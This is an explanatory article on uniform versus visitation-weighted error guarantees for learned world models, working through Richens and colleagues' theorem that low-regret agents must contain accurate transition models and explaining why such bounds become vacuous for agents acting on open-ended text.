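# Worst-case and visitation-weighted guarantees for learned world models

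## What does a guarantee about a learned world model say?

A world model is a learned estimate of how an environment responds to actions. Robots, game-playing programs and language-model agents can use one to predict the result of an action before taking it. No learned model is perfect, so researchers prove theorems that bound its error. A uniform, or worst-case, guarantee bounds the error in every situation the environment allows. A weighted guarantee bounds the average error, with each situation given a stated weight, usually how often the agent meets it. The two differ most for agents that handle open-ended text or real-world tasks, because these agents never meet most possible situations.

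Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) applies it to video generators, learned simulators and systems that predict observations and actions together, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of some aspect of an environment's structure, state or dynamics. Theorems need a narrower definition. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) define a world model as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities of moving from one state of the environment to the next. The term has that meaning here. This excludes a common looser usage, in which a network has a world model if its internal activations encode, say, the current position on a game board, even if the network can't predict how that position will change.

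### A five-state example

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, uses a small environment with five positions in a row. At each position, the agent can try to move left or right, and if the attempt fails, it stays put. Stepping off either end of the row returns the agent to the middle. Cifuentes does not specify the probabilities of success, so suppose that a move to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and a move to the left with probability 0.6.

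The positions are the states of this environment, and left and right are its actions. A transition is a triple of state, action and next state, with a probability written P(s'|s,a). From the middle, the action "right" leads to the next position with probability 0.8 and back to the middle with probability 0.2. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, given what has happened so far. A goal-conditioned agent is a policy that also takes a goal as input, so its behavior depends on the goal.

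Goals can have several parts. One of Cifuentes's goals is to reach either end of the row and then be in the middle on the next step. An agent that starts in the middle and always moves left will eventually reach the left end, and its next left move must then work, so it succeeds with probability 0.6. An agent that always moves right succeeds with probability 0.8, and no policy does better.

Regret measures the shortfall. If V is the agent's chance of success and V* the best achievable chance, then

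regret = 1 − V/V*

which is the form that Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses. The left-moving agent has regret 1 − 0.6/0.8 = 0.25. Because this is a ratio, an agent that manages 6% on a task where 8% is the best possible has the same regret of 0.25. Low regret means close to the best achievable, which on a hard task may still be failure nearly every time.

The same vocabulary applies to a wide range of problems. For example, in their textbook draft *Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Jiang and Kakade (2019) describe a conversational agent whose state is the transcript so far and whose action is the next thing to say. A transition probability is then the chance of a particular reply.

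### Measuring the error of a model

Suppose a model of the five-state environment estimates that "right" works with probability 0.7, when the true probability is 0.8. The model's probabilities of moving to the next position and of staying put are then each off by 0.1. Each of these is an entrywise error, the absolute difference between the estimated and true probabilities of a single transition.

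Total variation distance combines the entries for one state and action into a single number:

e(s,a) = ½ Σ |P̂(s'|s,a) − P(s'|s,a)|, summed over next states s'

where P̂ is the model's estimate. In the example it comes to ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1. It runs from 0, when the two distributions are equal, to 1, when they share no outcome at all, and it equals the largest disagreement between them about the probability of any event. Some authors leave out the half, Agarwal and colleagues among them, so their error figures are twice as large for the same model.

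Whether a theorem bounds entrywise error or total variation distance hardly matters with five states, but it matters a great deal with many, because a badly wrong prediction can still have a small error in every entry. For example, if an action leads to each of 1,000 states with equal probability, and a model spreads its probability evenly over only 500 of them, every entry is off by just 0.001. The total variation distance is 0.5, because the model gives zero probability to outcomes that occur half the time.

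A weighted guarantee also needs weights. The usual choice is the discounted visitation distribution, which Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, write as

d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Here sₜ is the state at time t, and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later visits count for less. The powers of γ add up to 1/(1 − γ), so the factor 1 − γ in front makes the weights sum to one. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Algorithms and Research*, interpret d(s) more intuitively as the probability that the agent is in s at a random time drawn from a geometric distribution, as if the agent stopped with probability 1 − γ after every step. The weight of a state-action pair is d(s) times the probability that the policy picks that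 action in s.

For the agent that starts in the middle and always moves right, with γ = 0.9, the middle gets weight 0.378, the next position 0.331 and the right end 0.291. Without discounting, each would get a third. Discounting shifts weight towards the start, though often only slightly. In an engine-replacement problem in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the starting state has weight 0.6897 with discounting and 0.6667 without. More importantly, the two positions on the left in the five-state example get zero weight because this agent never visits them.

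Goals can also be weighted by a goal distribution, which gives the probability that the agent receives each goal. Suppose 90% of requests are to reach the middle, which the agent always does, and the other 10% are the two-part goal above, which it attempts by going left. Its worst regret is then 0.25 and its average regret is 0.025.

### The largest error and the average error

The two kinds of guarantee can now stand next to each other, with e(s,a) for the total variation error at a state and action:

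Uniform: max e(s,a) ≤ ε, over all states s and actions a

Weighted: Σ d(s,a) e(s,a) ≤ ε, summed over all states s and actions a

Consider an environment with 100 states and a model that is exact in 99 of them. In the remaining state, where the agent spends 0.1% of its time, the model assigns all its probability to outcomes that never occur, whatever the action. The model's largest error is 1, the maximum possible, but its average error, weighted by the time the agent spends in each state, is 0.999 × 0 + 0.001 × 1 = 0.001.

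A uniform bound implies a weighted one for any choice of weights, because an average cannot exceed the maximum. In the other direction, if the weighted error is at most ε, then the average error over actions in a state of weight w is at most ε/w. For the bad state this gives 0.001/0.001 = 1, which is a trivial bound. The weighted error also depends on the policy as well as the model. If the policy changes so that the agent spends half its time in the bad state, the weighted error of the same model becomes 0.5.

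People settle for guarantees based on average error mostly because that is the error learning reduces. A model usually learns by reducing its prediction error on data that some policy has collected, and that error is an average over the states in the data. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two measures and remark that a small maximum error over all states and actions is hard to achieve, or even to assess, in practice. *On the Performance Bounds of some Policy Search Dynamic Programming Algorithms* (2013) makes the same criticism of older theory, whose worst-case bounds had limited scope because the learning methods people used controlled only weighted errors.

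Rarely visited states can be the ones that matter. Kakade and Langford give the example of a chain of states with a goal at the far right, where two of the three actions move the agent left and one moves it right. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps on average to cross a chain of length 50. The goal has almost no weight in that agent's visitation distribution, even though the task is to reach it. Their remedy was to weight states more evenly than the agent's visits do, which requires a way to restart the agent in states it would not reach by itself.

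A weighted guarantee depends on the choice of weights, which is made separately for states, actions and goals. A guarantee can be uniform in one of these and weighted in another. Suppose the agent that always moves right has a model with the correct probabilities for "right", but the model assigns probability 0 to "left" working when the true probability is 0.6. The model's error is 0 when weighted by this agent's states and actions, since the agent never goes left. If we instead average over visited states but take the worst action in each, the error is 0.6. The second version is preferable if the agent might ever consider going left.

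Published theorems mix the forms in this way. One result in Luo and colleagues' survey averages the model's error over the collected data, but requires the new policy to stay close to the data-collecting policy at every state. Nayebi averages both the regret and the model's error, with equal weights on all transitions and on a family of test goals, so the guarantee is weighted but its weights do not depend on visits. In the 100-state example, weighting the states equally would give an error of 0.01, ten times the visitation-weighted figure.

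### Planning results and necessity theorems

Theorems about world models also differ in their assumptions and conclusions. Planning results assume an accurate model and show that decisions based on it will be good. In the five-state environment, suppose an agent estimates each of the two success probabilities to within ε and, for the two-part goal, heads for the end with the higher estimate. Its chance of success is at most 2ε below the best possible, because at worst it overestimates one probability by ε and underestimates the other by ε. The true probabilities differ by 0.2, so any ε below 0.1 guarantees the right choice. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, extends this kind of reasoning to long sequences of decisions.

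Necessity theorems start from good decisions and conclude something about the model. Suppose an observer doesn't know how often either move works, but knows that the agent's regret on the two-part goal is at most 0.1. The observer sees the agent head right and keep going. The agent's chance of success is then the probability that "right" works, which must be at least 0.9 times the best achievable chance. So "right" works at least 0.9 times as often as "left". Richens and colleagues' theorem uses many such either-or choices, each of which gives an inequality about the environment, and together they determine each transition probability to within a stated error.

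Richens and colleagues relate their result to two older problems. Planning finds a policy given a model and a goal, and inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal given a policy and a model. Their necessity theorem covers the remaining case, recovering the model given the policy and the goals. They add that recovering a model from an agent's policy does not show that the agent uses that model to plan.

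Nayebi points out that the classical results in control theory show only that an optimal agent *can* be built around a model or a similar summary of its experience, not that every good agent must have one. The converse needs its own proof and assumptions.

The direction of proof also matters when accuracy at every state is replaced with accuracy on average. This makes a planning result apply to more models, because accuracy is an assumption there, but it weakens a necessity theorem, where accuracy is the conclusion. In a necessity theorem, the assumption to weaken is the one about regret. Richens and colleagues assume low regret on every goal up to a certain depth, which is the number of sub-goals the agent must achieve in order. Nayebi assumes only low average regret, and proves only that the model is accurate on average.

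### When a bound is vacuous

Researchers call a bound vacuous if it is true but no better than what holds without any knowledge of the environment. Whether a bound is vacuous therefore depends on the baseline, and papers use different ones. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives as its example a bound that allows an error rate above 100%. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, compare with random guessing, which has an error rate of 1 − 1/V for a vocabulary of V tokens (the words and word-pieces a language model predicts). On a yes-or-no question, a guarantee that the error rate is at most 70% passes the first test but fails the second, because random guessing has an error rate of 50%.

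The choice of baseline matters just as much for world models. Richens and colleagues call an entrywise error bound trivial when it equals 1, since two probabilities can never differ by more than that. But guessing 0.5 for every transition probability gives an error of at most 0.5, so a bound between 0.5 and 1 is hardly more informative than a bound of 1.

Averaging the entrywise errors makes them even more misleading. In an environment with 1,000 states, a model that always predicts that all 1,000 are equally likely to come next has learned nothing. Yet for any state and action, its entrywise errors add up to less than 2, so their average over the 1,000 possible next states is below 0.002, whatever the true transition probabilities are. A theorem that guaranteed an average entrywise error of 0.002 in this environment would therefore guarantee nothing, although the figure looks like near-perfect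 accuracy. The same model's error in total variation distance can be as high as 0.999.

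## What does the theorem covering every state and every goal prove?

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent has low regret on every goal up to a certain depth, its policy determines every transition probability to within an error that shrinks as the depth grows. An observer could therefore build a model of the whole environment by giving the agent goals and watching its first moves, without observing the environment itself.

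### The assumptions and the bound

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that stay the same over time. The agent always sees which state it is in. The environment must also be communicating, meaning that from any state, some sequence of actions can lead to any other. The five-state row qualifies because both moves sometimes work and stepping off an end leads back to the middle.

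Goals consist of conditions that must hold now, at the next step, or eventually (at some later time). A goal can require a sequence of these conditions or offer alternative sequences, and its depth n is the length of the longest one. Richens and colleagues give the example of a maintenance robot that must either repair a machine through a fixed series of operations or find an engineer and report the fault. If a competent robot chooses to find the engineer, the repair probably had a lower chance of success. The proof derives precise numbers from choices like this one.

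The agent is deterministic, so it always makes the same move given the same history and goal, and its regret is at most δ on every goal of depth n or less. Theorem 1 then gives an estimate P̂ of every transition probability, with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is short for the true probability P(s'|s,a). This is an entrywise bound, and it holds for every state, action and next state.

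Halving the error takes about four times the depth. An agent with regret 0.9 needs only about nine times the depth of an agent with regret 0.1 to get the same bound. When the regret δ is small and the depth n is large, the error shrinks faster, as O(δ/√n) + O(1/n).

### How the proof works

The proof considers one transition at a time. In the five-state example, one such transition is the move "right" from the middle to the next position, which succeeds with probability 0.8. The agent can meet the diagnostic goal for this transition by completing either of two tasks. In both, it has to go to the middle, try "right", and return to the middle to try again, for N tries in total. The first task requires the agent to open with the action "right" and then have at most k of the N tries succeed. The second requires it to open with "left" and then have more than k succeed. The opening action only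 commits the agent to one of the tasks.

The opening counts as one sub-goal. Each try counts as two sub-goals, the first for reaching the middle and taking the action, and the second for landing in the required place. N tries therefore need a depth of 2N + 1, so a depth of 101 allows 50 tries.

The agent can't influence whether a try works. It only has to return to the middle each time, and because there is no deadline, some policy in a finite communicating environment does so with probability 1. The number of successes X then follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. The highest achievable probability of completing the first task is Pr(X ≤ k), and for the second it is Pr(X > k).

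Low regret now turns the opening move into an inequality. If the agent opens with "right", its chance of success is at most Pr(X ≤ k). It must also be at least 1 − δ times the best chance on either task, so

Pr(X ≤ k) ≥ (1 − δ) Pr(X > k).

If the agent opens with "left", the same inequality holds with the two probabilities swapped.

The observer raises k from 0 to N and looks for k\*, the smallest k at which the agent opens with "right". There must be one, because at k = N the first task can't fail and the second can't succeed. With 50 tries and δ = 0.1, the numbers near the flip are:

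- At k = 39, the first task has a chance of 0.416 and the second 0.584. Opening with "right" would mean a regret of at least 0.29, so the agent must open with "left".
- At k = 40, the chances are 0.556 and 0.444. Opening with "left" would mean a regret of at least 0.20, so the agent must open with "right".

The agent's choice flips at k\* = 40, and the estimate is k\*/N = 40/50 = 0.8, which is exactly right.

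The general error bound comes from the two inequalities on either side of the flip. Together they imply that Pr(X ≤ k\*) and Pr(X ≥ k\*) are both at least (1 − δ)/(2 − δ). For a perfect agent this is ½, which makes k\* a median of the distribution. For δ = 0.1 it is 0.474, so k\* can be slightly off. The one-sided Chebyshev inequality limits how far off: a random quantity lies t or more standard deviations above its mean with probability at most 1/(1 + t²), and the same holds below the mean. A tail of (1 − δ)/(2 − δ) is therefore possible only if t² ≤ 1/(1 − δ). Since X has mean NP and standard deviation √(NP(1 − P)),

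|k\* − NP| ≤ √( NP(1 − P) / (1 − δ) ).

Dividing by N and substituting N = (n − 1)/2 gives the bound in the theorem.

### How accurate the recovered model is

For an agent with regret 0.1, the bound on the error is:

| True probability | Depth 101 | Depth 1,001 | Depth 10,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.075 | 0.024 | 0.0075 |
| 0.8 | 0.060 | 0.019 | 0.0060 |
| 0.01 | 0.015 | 0.0047 | 0.0015 |

The bottom row has the smallest error bound, but at depth 101 that bound is larger than the transition's probability of 0.01, and the recovered model misses the transition altogether. The chance of no success in 50 tries is 0.605, so the agent already prefers "at most 0 successes" to "more than 0", which puts the flip at k\* = 0 and makes the estimate 0. The same happens for any transition with a probability below about 1.3%. For the bound to guarantee an estimate within a tenth of the true value,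 a 1% transition needs a depth of about 22,000. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that agents with some regret or a limited depth don't have to learn transitions of low enough probability.

The bound is zero when P is exactly 0 or 1. This is correct because an agent with regret below 1 never picks an impossible task over a certain one. But an observer who gets an estimate of 0 can't tell whether the transition is impossible or rare.

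For more common transitions, the bound is pessimistic. A flip at 40 out of 50 with δ = 0.1 is possible only if the true probability lies between about 0.78 and 0.81, a much narrower range than the 0.06 in the table suggests. Chebyshev's inequality holds for any distribution, whereas a binomial distribution with many tries is close to a normal one. Using the normal approximation, Richens and colleagues get an approximate bound of

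δ√( πP(1 − P) / (8N) ) + (½ + √(2π)) / N.

For a fifty-fifty transition at depth 101, this is 0.065, hardly better than 0.075. At depth 10,001, it is 0.0010 instead of 0.0075. The approximation holds only when NP(1 − P) is much larger than 1, so it doesn't help with the 1% transition at depth 101, where NP(1 − P) is about 0.5.

### Why the guarantee covers every state

The theorem assumes that the agent has low regret on every goal, including the diagnostic goals specific to each transition. To achieve those goals for a transition out of a remote state, the agent must visit that state N times. The guarantee therefore covers every state, even those the agent would rarely visit without such goals.

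In the five-state example, the agent that always moves right has the maximum regret of 1 when its goal is to reach one of the two positions on the left. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't apply to this agent, so it can't be used to conclude that the agent's model is bad.

Two features of the setup make remote states unusually easy to cover. First, "eventually" has no time limit, so an agent that crosses Kakade and Langford's 50-state chain by moving at random does as well under this theorem as one that goes straight to the far end. Second, the observer reads only the agent's first move, so the agent never has to reach a remote state for the observer to get an answer.

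The number of goals is large but manageable in small environments. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state. With 50 tries, each combination has 51 diagnostic goals, for a total of about 100,000. Richens and colleagues note that a binary search over k is much quicker than trying every value, and in this example it would take about six queries per transition. However, the number of combinations grows with the square of the number of states.

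### Reading the proof one transition at a time

The proof bounds the error for each transition separately. If the agent has regret at most δ on the diagnostic goals for one transition, the bound holds for that transition, whatever the agent does on other goals. The bound uses only the two goals on either side of the flip, although the observer doesn't know in advance which two. The agent also needs a reliable way back to the transition's starting state, but it can have one without accurate estimates of the probabilities along the way.

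Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models in Pieces*, turn this local reading into a theorem of its own. They define a set of goals as specific to a transition if the best achievable chance on each goal depends on the probability of that transition and no other. Their diagnostic goals compare exactly r successes with exactly r + 1, and for regret below ½ on these goals they bound the error at that transition by

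1 / (2(N + 1)(1 − 2δ)) + δP(1 − P) / (1 − 2δ).

For a fifty-fifty transition with 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this is 0.044, compared with 0.075 from Theorem 1. But the second term stays at 0.031 regardless of the number of tries. With many tries, exactly r and exactly r + 1 successes are almost equally likely over a wide range of r, so an agent with some regret can pick either. If δ stays at 0.1, Theorem 1 gives the tighter bound beyond a depth of about 490.

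They also argue that the original assumption is unrealistic, because regret compounds. If an agent has a regret of 5% on some goal and has to achieve it 45 times in a row, returning to the start in between, its chance of success relative to the best agent's is at most 0.95⁴⁵, or about 0.1, so its regret is at least about 90%. With enough repetitions, the regret of any imperfect agent whose moves depend only on the current state and the goal exceeds any fixed δ below 1. The argument assumes that the agent approaches each repetition as it would the single goal, which a goal-conditioned agent doesn't have to do. Still, it makes one of the more striking conclusions in Richens and colleagues' paper less useful in practice. They conclude that an agent achieving long-horizon goals even with a high failure rate must have learned a highly accurate model. This is true if the failure rate stays below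 a fixed level as the depth increases, but for most imperfect agents it probably won't.

To use the local reading, someone has to establish where the agent is competent. The agent's behavior alone can't establish this, because Lu and colleagues show that when an agent does badly on a set of goals, one can construct a false model of the environment in which the same behavior would count as good. They instead compare the range implied by the agent's choices with the true transition probability, and certify the transition if the probability falls within that range. This requires already knowing the probability, for example from a simulator, so the method can be used to audit an agent but not to discover how an unknown environment works.

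They tried it on agents planning in a maze of 625 cells. The agents took near-optimal routes to a key and a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper were at uncertified ones. The recovered probabilities were also more accurate at certified transitions, though partly because the filter keeps only the transitions where the agent's choices fit the truth.

Other results relax the assumption differently. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (Khetarpal, Comanici and colleagues, 2026) proves that agents that can carry out a set of instructed skills must have a partial world model. Richens and colleagues also report an experiment with agents whose regret was low only on average.

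### Agents that pursue only immediate outcomes

Theorem 1 gives no information at depth 1, where its formula divides by zero. Theorem 2 shows that a better proof would not change this. It concerns a myopic agent, which is optimal for every goal of the form "be in one of these states after the next step" but may fail at every other goal. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy places no limits on the transition probabilities.

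In the proof, the agent's choices show which action is most likely to lead to each set of target states. If all actions have exactly the same effects, every choice is optimal, and the shared probability of any given next state could be anything from 0 to 1. Any pattern of choices is compatible with such an environment, so none can rule out any value of that probability.

An environment in which actions make no difference is an odd basis for the argument. In most environments the agent's choices would reveal something, but only comparisons between actions, such as that "right" is more likely than "left" to reach a given position. With a deeper goal, the observer can compare a transition's chance of success with its chance of failure, which provides a fixed reference point. At depth 3 there is one try, and a perfect agent's first move shows whether P is above or below ½. Each additional try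 lets the observer estimate P more precisely.

The precision in Theorem 1 comes from asking the same agent to pursue many different goals, and planning far ahead for one goal would not be enough. *How much information does an optimal policy contain about its environment?*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong, considers an agent that maximizes a single reward over many steps. An observer starts out treating all environments as equally likely, then learns the agent's optimal policy. The policy picks one action in each state, and almost always only one action is optimal, so the observer gains log₂(number of actions) bits per state. That makes 5 bits for the five-state example and about 46 bits for 20 states and 5 actions, whereas a list of exact transition probabilities would take infinitely many bits.

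### Random choices and hidden states

A deterministic agent has to commit to one of the two tasks, but an agent that can randomize can choose its opening move by flipping a coin. If it then carries out either task as well as possible, it succeeds exactly half the time, because the two tasks' chances of success add up to 1. Its regret on every diagnostic goal is therefore at most ½, and its opening moves contain no information about P.

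Cifuentes proves that for agents with regret below ½ this escape is closed. Such an agent must favor the likelier task whenever the two chances are far enough apart, and the observer estimates P from the point where the preference changes. With L = log(2(1 − δ)/(1 − 2δ)), the error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P)L / N ) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N.

For a fifty-fifty transition with 50 tries and δ = 0.1, this bound is 0.12, compared with 0.075 for a deterministic agent. With δ = 0.45, the bounds are 0.21 and 0.095. The observer also needs to know the probability of each opening move, which in practice requires asking the same question many times.

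The same bound holds if the agent can't see which state it is in and receives only observations that may be ambiguous or useless. Surprisingly, this includes environments in which every state looks the same. After the opening move, an agent can do as well as possible on a diagnostic goal by moving at random, because it will eventually be in the right state and take the right action, and each time this happens the transition occurs with probability P. Only the opening move requires any knowledge, because the best choice depends on P.

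Cifuentes acknowledges how much the result depends on the problem's setup. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can achieve a goal without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to observations, and all states looked the same, an agent could be optimal without knowing anything about the transition probabilities. A penalty for taking a long time might also make the result false, because moving at random would no longer be optimal.

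Cifuentes also narrows the set of goals the agent has to be good at. Written out in full, a diagnostic goal with 50 tries lists every possible pattern of successes and failures as a separate alternative, which makes 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, alternatives. Goals with two alternatives are enough. For example, a goal can require that either the first r tries all succeed or the first m all fail. The best achievable chances are Pʳ and (1 − P)ᵐ, so the agent's opening move shows which is larger. When P is at most ½, fixing m = N and varying r determines the ratio log(1 − P)/log P to within 1/N, and P can be calculated from that ratio. When P is above ½, success and failure swap roles.

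For an optimal agent, the error is then at most 2 log(N + 1)/N, which shrinks faster than the 1/√N of Theorem 1, and a similar rate holds for regret below ½. The result requires a less general agent than Theorem 1 does, but at moderate depths it also yields a cruder model. The new bound becomes smaller than Theorem 1's only after about 700 tries. At 50 tries, it is 0.16 compared with 0.07, and the method estimates any probability below about 5.6% as 0.

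### What it means for an agent to contain a model

In these theorems, an agent contains a model if a fixed procedure can recover the transition probabilities from its policy, without access to the agent's internals or data from the environment. A lookup table of moves, with nothing in it that resembles a simulator, would contain a model in this sense if its moves were good enough. The word "need" in the title of the conference version, *General agents need world models* (Richens, Everitt and Abel, 2025), can suggest that the agent consults a model when it acts, which the proof doesn't show.

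If the agent is a neural network, its actions are computed from its internal activations, so those activations must contain the information. But the theorem doesn't help locate it, and the LessWrong explainer warns that information in an agent's actions is far from being an internal structure that deserves to be called a world model.

The claim has more content than some older ones, such as the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is often cited as showing that every good controller of a system must be a model of that system. Richens and colleagues object that it shows only that the controller's policy is deterministic, which is true even of a policy that takes the same action in every state. By contrast, their procedure returns numbers that someone can check against the environment.

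The procedure recovers the true environment, to within the stated error, rather than the agent's beliefs about it. An agent with an excellent model can still plan badly, in which case its regret is high and the theorem doesn't apply. Richens and colleagues describe a variant for studying beliefs. It assumes that the agent's choices are nearly optimal according to its own model, whether or not that model is accurate, and the same procedure then recovers that model.

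Even perfect transition probabilities usually don't show which parts of a state cause the others. If a state consists of a room's temperature and the reading on its thermometer, the probabilities describe how the two change together, but usually not which one causes the other. Richens and colleagues note that an agent can achieve every goal in a fixed environment without knowing this, but would need to know it to adapt when the environment changes.

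## Why does a bound on every state become empty for open-ended text?

The number of states doesn't appear in Theorem 1's error bound, so the guarantee looks just as strong for 10¹⁰⁰ states as for five. But for text, some of the theorem's assumptions can't be met in practice, and others are false however good the agent is.

To apply the theorem to text, let the state be the transcript so far. At each step the agent adds a token, and the other party (a person, a website or a program) replies with one. A transition probability is then the chance of a particular reply.

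### Too many states to check

A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 100,000²⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, different transcripts of 20 tokens, about the length of a sentence. A training set of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of these transcripts.

Nayebi puts the number of diagnostic goals on the order of n|A||S|², where n is the number of tries. With 50 tries, that is about 5 × 10²⁰⁶. Most of these goals are pointless because they concern transcripts that can't follow one another. The next transcript has to repeat the current one and then add the agent's token and a reply. Excluding the impossible pairs still leaves 100,000 replies to each of 100,000 actions in each of 10¹⁰⁰ transcripts, or 10¹¹⁰ transitions, compared with 2,000 in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions.

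As stated, Theorem 1 requires low regret on a far larger set, namely every goal up to the given depth. Cifuentes calculates that this set grows as 2^(2^(n|S||A|)), where n is now the depth. For the five-state row at a depth of 3, this is a number with over 300 million digits, so nobody could test an agent on the full set even in a toy environment. Allowing only goals with two alternatives still leaves about 10¹⁸ goals.

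None of this contradicts the theorem. An agent could have low regret on goals that nobody has checked, just as a calculator can add any two 20-digit numbers although nobody has tried all 10⁴⁰ pairs. But there are too many cases for anyone to confirm the assumption one by one, or for an agent to learn each case separately, so the agent would have to generalize correctly from a tiny fraction of them.

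Excluding gibberish still leaves too many transcripts to cover. If only ten tokens make sense at each point, there are 10²⁰ sensible transcripts of 20 tokens, a million times more than the training set contains. At 100 tokens the number is back to 10¹⁰⁰. Excluding gibberish also changes the kind of guarantee, because it gives some states a weight of zero.

### A single complete failure

For a transition with probability 0.5, Theorem 1 guarantees an error of at most 0.1 if (n − 1)(1 − δ) is at least 50, where n is the depth and δ is the agent's worst regret on any goal. An agent with regret 0.9 needs a depth of 501, and one with regret 0.999 needs a depth of 50,001. No depth is enough when the regret is 1, so a single achievable goal at which the agent never succeeds removes the guarantee for every transition.

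This already happens in small environments. Richens and colleagues trained agents on up to 10,000 steps of experience in an environment with 20 states, and the agents failed completely on some goals at every goal depth tested. For text, such failures are practically certain. Suppose an agent fails completely on one diagnostic goal in a trillion. It would probably fail none of the roughly 100,000 diagnostic goals in the 20-state environment, but it would fail about 5 × 10⁹⁹ of the 5 × 10¹¹¹ goals that remain for text.

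This problem is partly due to how the theorem is stated. The proof treats each transition separately, so a failure needs to remove the bound only for the transition it concerns. The bound then holds for every transition except those where the agent fails, and for text nobody could list the exceptions. Lu and colleagues call uniform guarantees vacuous in a large goal space for this reason. They compare them to methods that plan for the worst environment consistent with the data, which are known to be too cautious.

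### From single probabilities to whole distributions

Theorem 1's bound is entrywise, but to predict a reply, an agent needs the whole distribution over possible replies.

Suppose K replies are equally likely, so each has probability 1/K. Write m for (n − 1)(1 − δ). The theorem bounds each of the K errors by √(2(1/K)(1 − 1/K)/m), and estimates impossible replies correctly as 0. Half the sum of the errors is therefore at most

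½ · K · √( 2(1/K)(1 − 1/K) / m ) = √( (K − 1) / (2m) ).

For this to be at most 0.1, m must be at least 50(K − 1), or roughly 50K. Each try takes two sub-goals, so a perfect agent needs about 25K tries:

| Equally likely replies | Goal depth | Tries |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 51 | 25 |
| 1,000 | about 50,000 | about 25,000 |
| 100,000 | about 5 million | about 2.5 million |

The requirement is reasonable given what the agent has to know, because by this calculation someone who repeatedly watched the same exchange and counted the replies would also need 25K observations to bring the expected error down to 0.1. The looseness of the bound is not the only problem. With 1,000 equally likely replies and 500 tries, the chance that a given reply never occurs is 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.61, so the procedure estimates the probability of every reply as 0, just as it does for the 1% transition at depth 101. Each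 entry is off by only 0.001, but no reply is possible in the recovered model.

Equal probabilities are the worst case. If one reply has a probability of 0.9 and 999 others share the rest, a depth of about 5,300 is enough. With Lu and colleagues' better diagnostic goals, each error for a perfect agent is at most 1/(2(N + 1)), so 2.5K tries are enough instead of 25K, but the number still grows in proportion to K.

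The value of K depends on what counts as one step. If the other party's 20-token reply counts as one step, K can be as large as 10¹⁰⁰, and the required depth is about 5 × 10¹⁰¹. Predicting the reply token by token requires far less depth. Lu and colleagues prove that over n steps, the total variation distance between two models' predictions is at most n times their largest error in a single step. A per-token error of 0.005 therefore keeps the error over the whole reply to at most 0.1. With 100,000 equally likely tokens, this requires a depth of about 2 billion, which is still enormous, but a suitable description of the environment has made it far smaller than 5 × 10¹⁰¹.

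### Text never returns to an earlier state

Theorem 1 also assumes that the environment is communicating, meaning that the agent can get from any state to any other. Nayebi explains that this excludes environments with permanently isolated regions. A growing transcript does not satisfy the assumption, because tokens are never removed and the agent therefore cannot return to an earlier state.

This undermines the diagnostic goals, which require the agent to return to the same state for every try. With two or more tries, the best achievable chance of success is 0, and the regret formula divides by zero. Richens and colleagues' own condition avoids the division by requiring the agent's chance of success to be at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance, but every agent satisfies that condition when the best achievable chance is 0. Even an agent that picks tokens at random counts as perfect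 on these goals, so low regret on them implies nothing about an agent's model.

A single try doesn't work either, because the opening move becomes part of the transcript. Suppose an observer wants to know how likely a certain reply is after a transcript in which the agent's first word was "yes". An agent that opens with "no" can never reach that transcript, so the best opening is "yes" whether the reply has a probability of 1% or 99%.

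The theorem fails here in principle, so a more capable agent would not help. Someone outside has to return the agent to the same state, which a tester can do as often as necessary by pasting the same transcript into a fresh session. This works if the other party is a program that the tester can also restart. But a person remembers the earlier conversation and may answer differently the second time, which violates the assumption that transition probabilities stay the same.

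If the agent can restart only from a blank transcript, it must wait until the other party happens to repeat its half of the conversation. If that half is ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.1, each try takes 10¹⁰ conversations on average. The theorem allows this wait because its goals have no deadlines.

The state could instead be defined as only the last 20 tokens. The agent can then return to earlier states, but the next reply may depend on text before those tokens, so the state no longer determines the transition probabilities. Cifuentes's extension to hidden states doesn't solve this, because it still requires the underlying environment to be communicating.

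Some real-world tasks have the same problem. An agent that handles correspondence can't unsend an email, whereas a warehouse robot can usually go back to where it started.

### How many bits an optimal policy carries

Even with resets, an agent has to store what it knows. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, prove that an optimal deterministic policy for a single reward function carries exactly |S| log₂|A| bits of information about its environment. This formula gives the 5 bits in the five-state row. The proof compares any two of the |A|^|S| possible policies. If the first is optimal in some environment, the second becomes optimal when the effects of their two actions are swapped in every state where they differ. Each policy is therefore optimal in an equal share of all possible environments.

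Identifying one of 100,000 actions takes 16.6 bits per state, or 1.7 × 10¹⁰¹ bits for all transcripts of 20 tokens. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each stores 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. That is more than enough for all transcripts of two tokens, which require 1.7 × 10¹¹ bits, but too small by a factor of 1,000 for three tokens.

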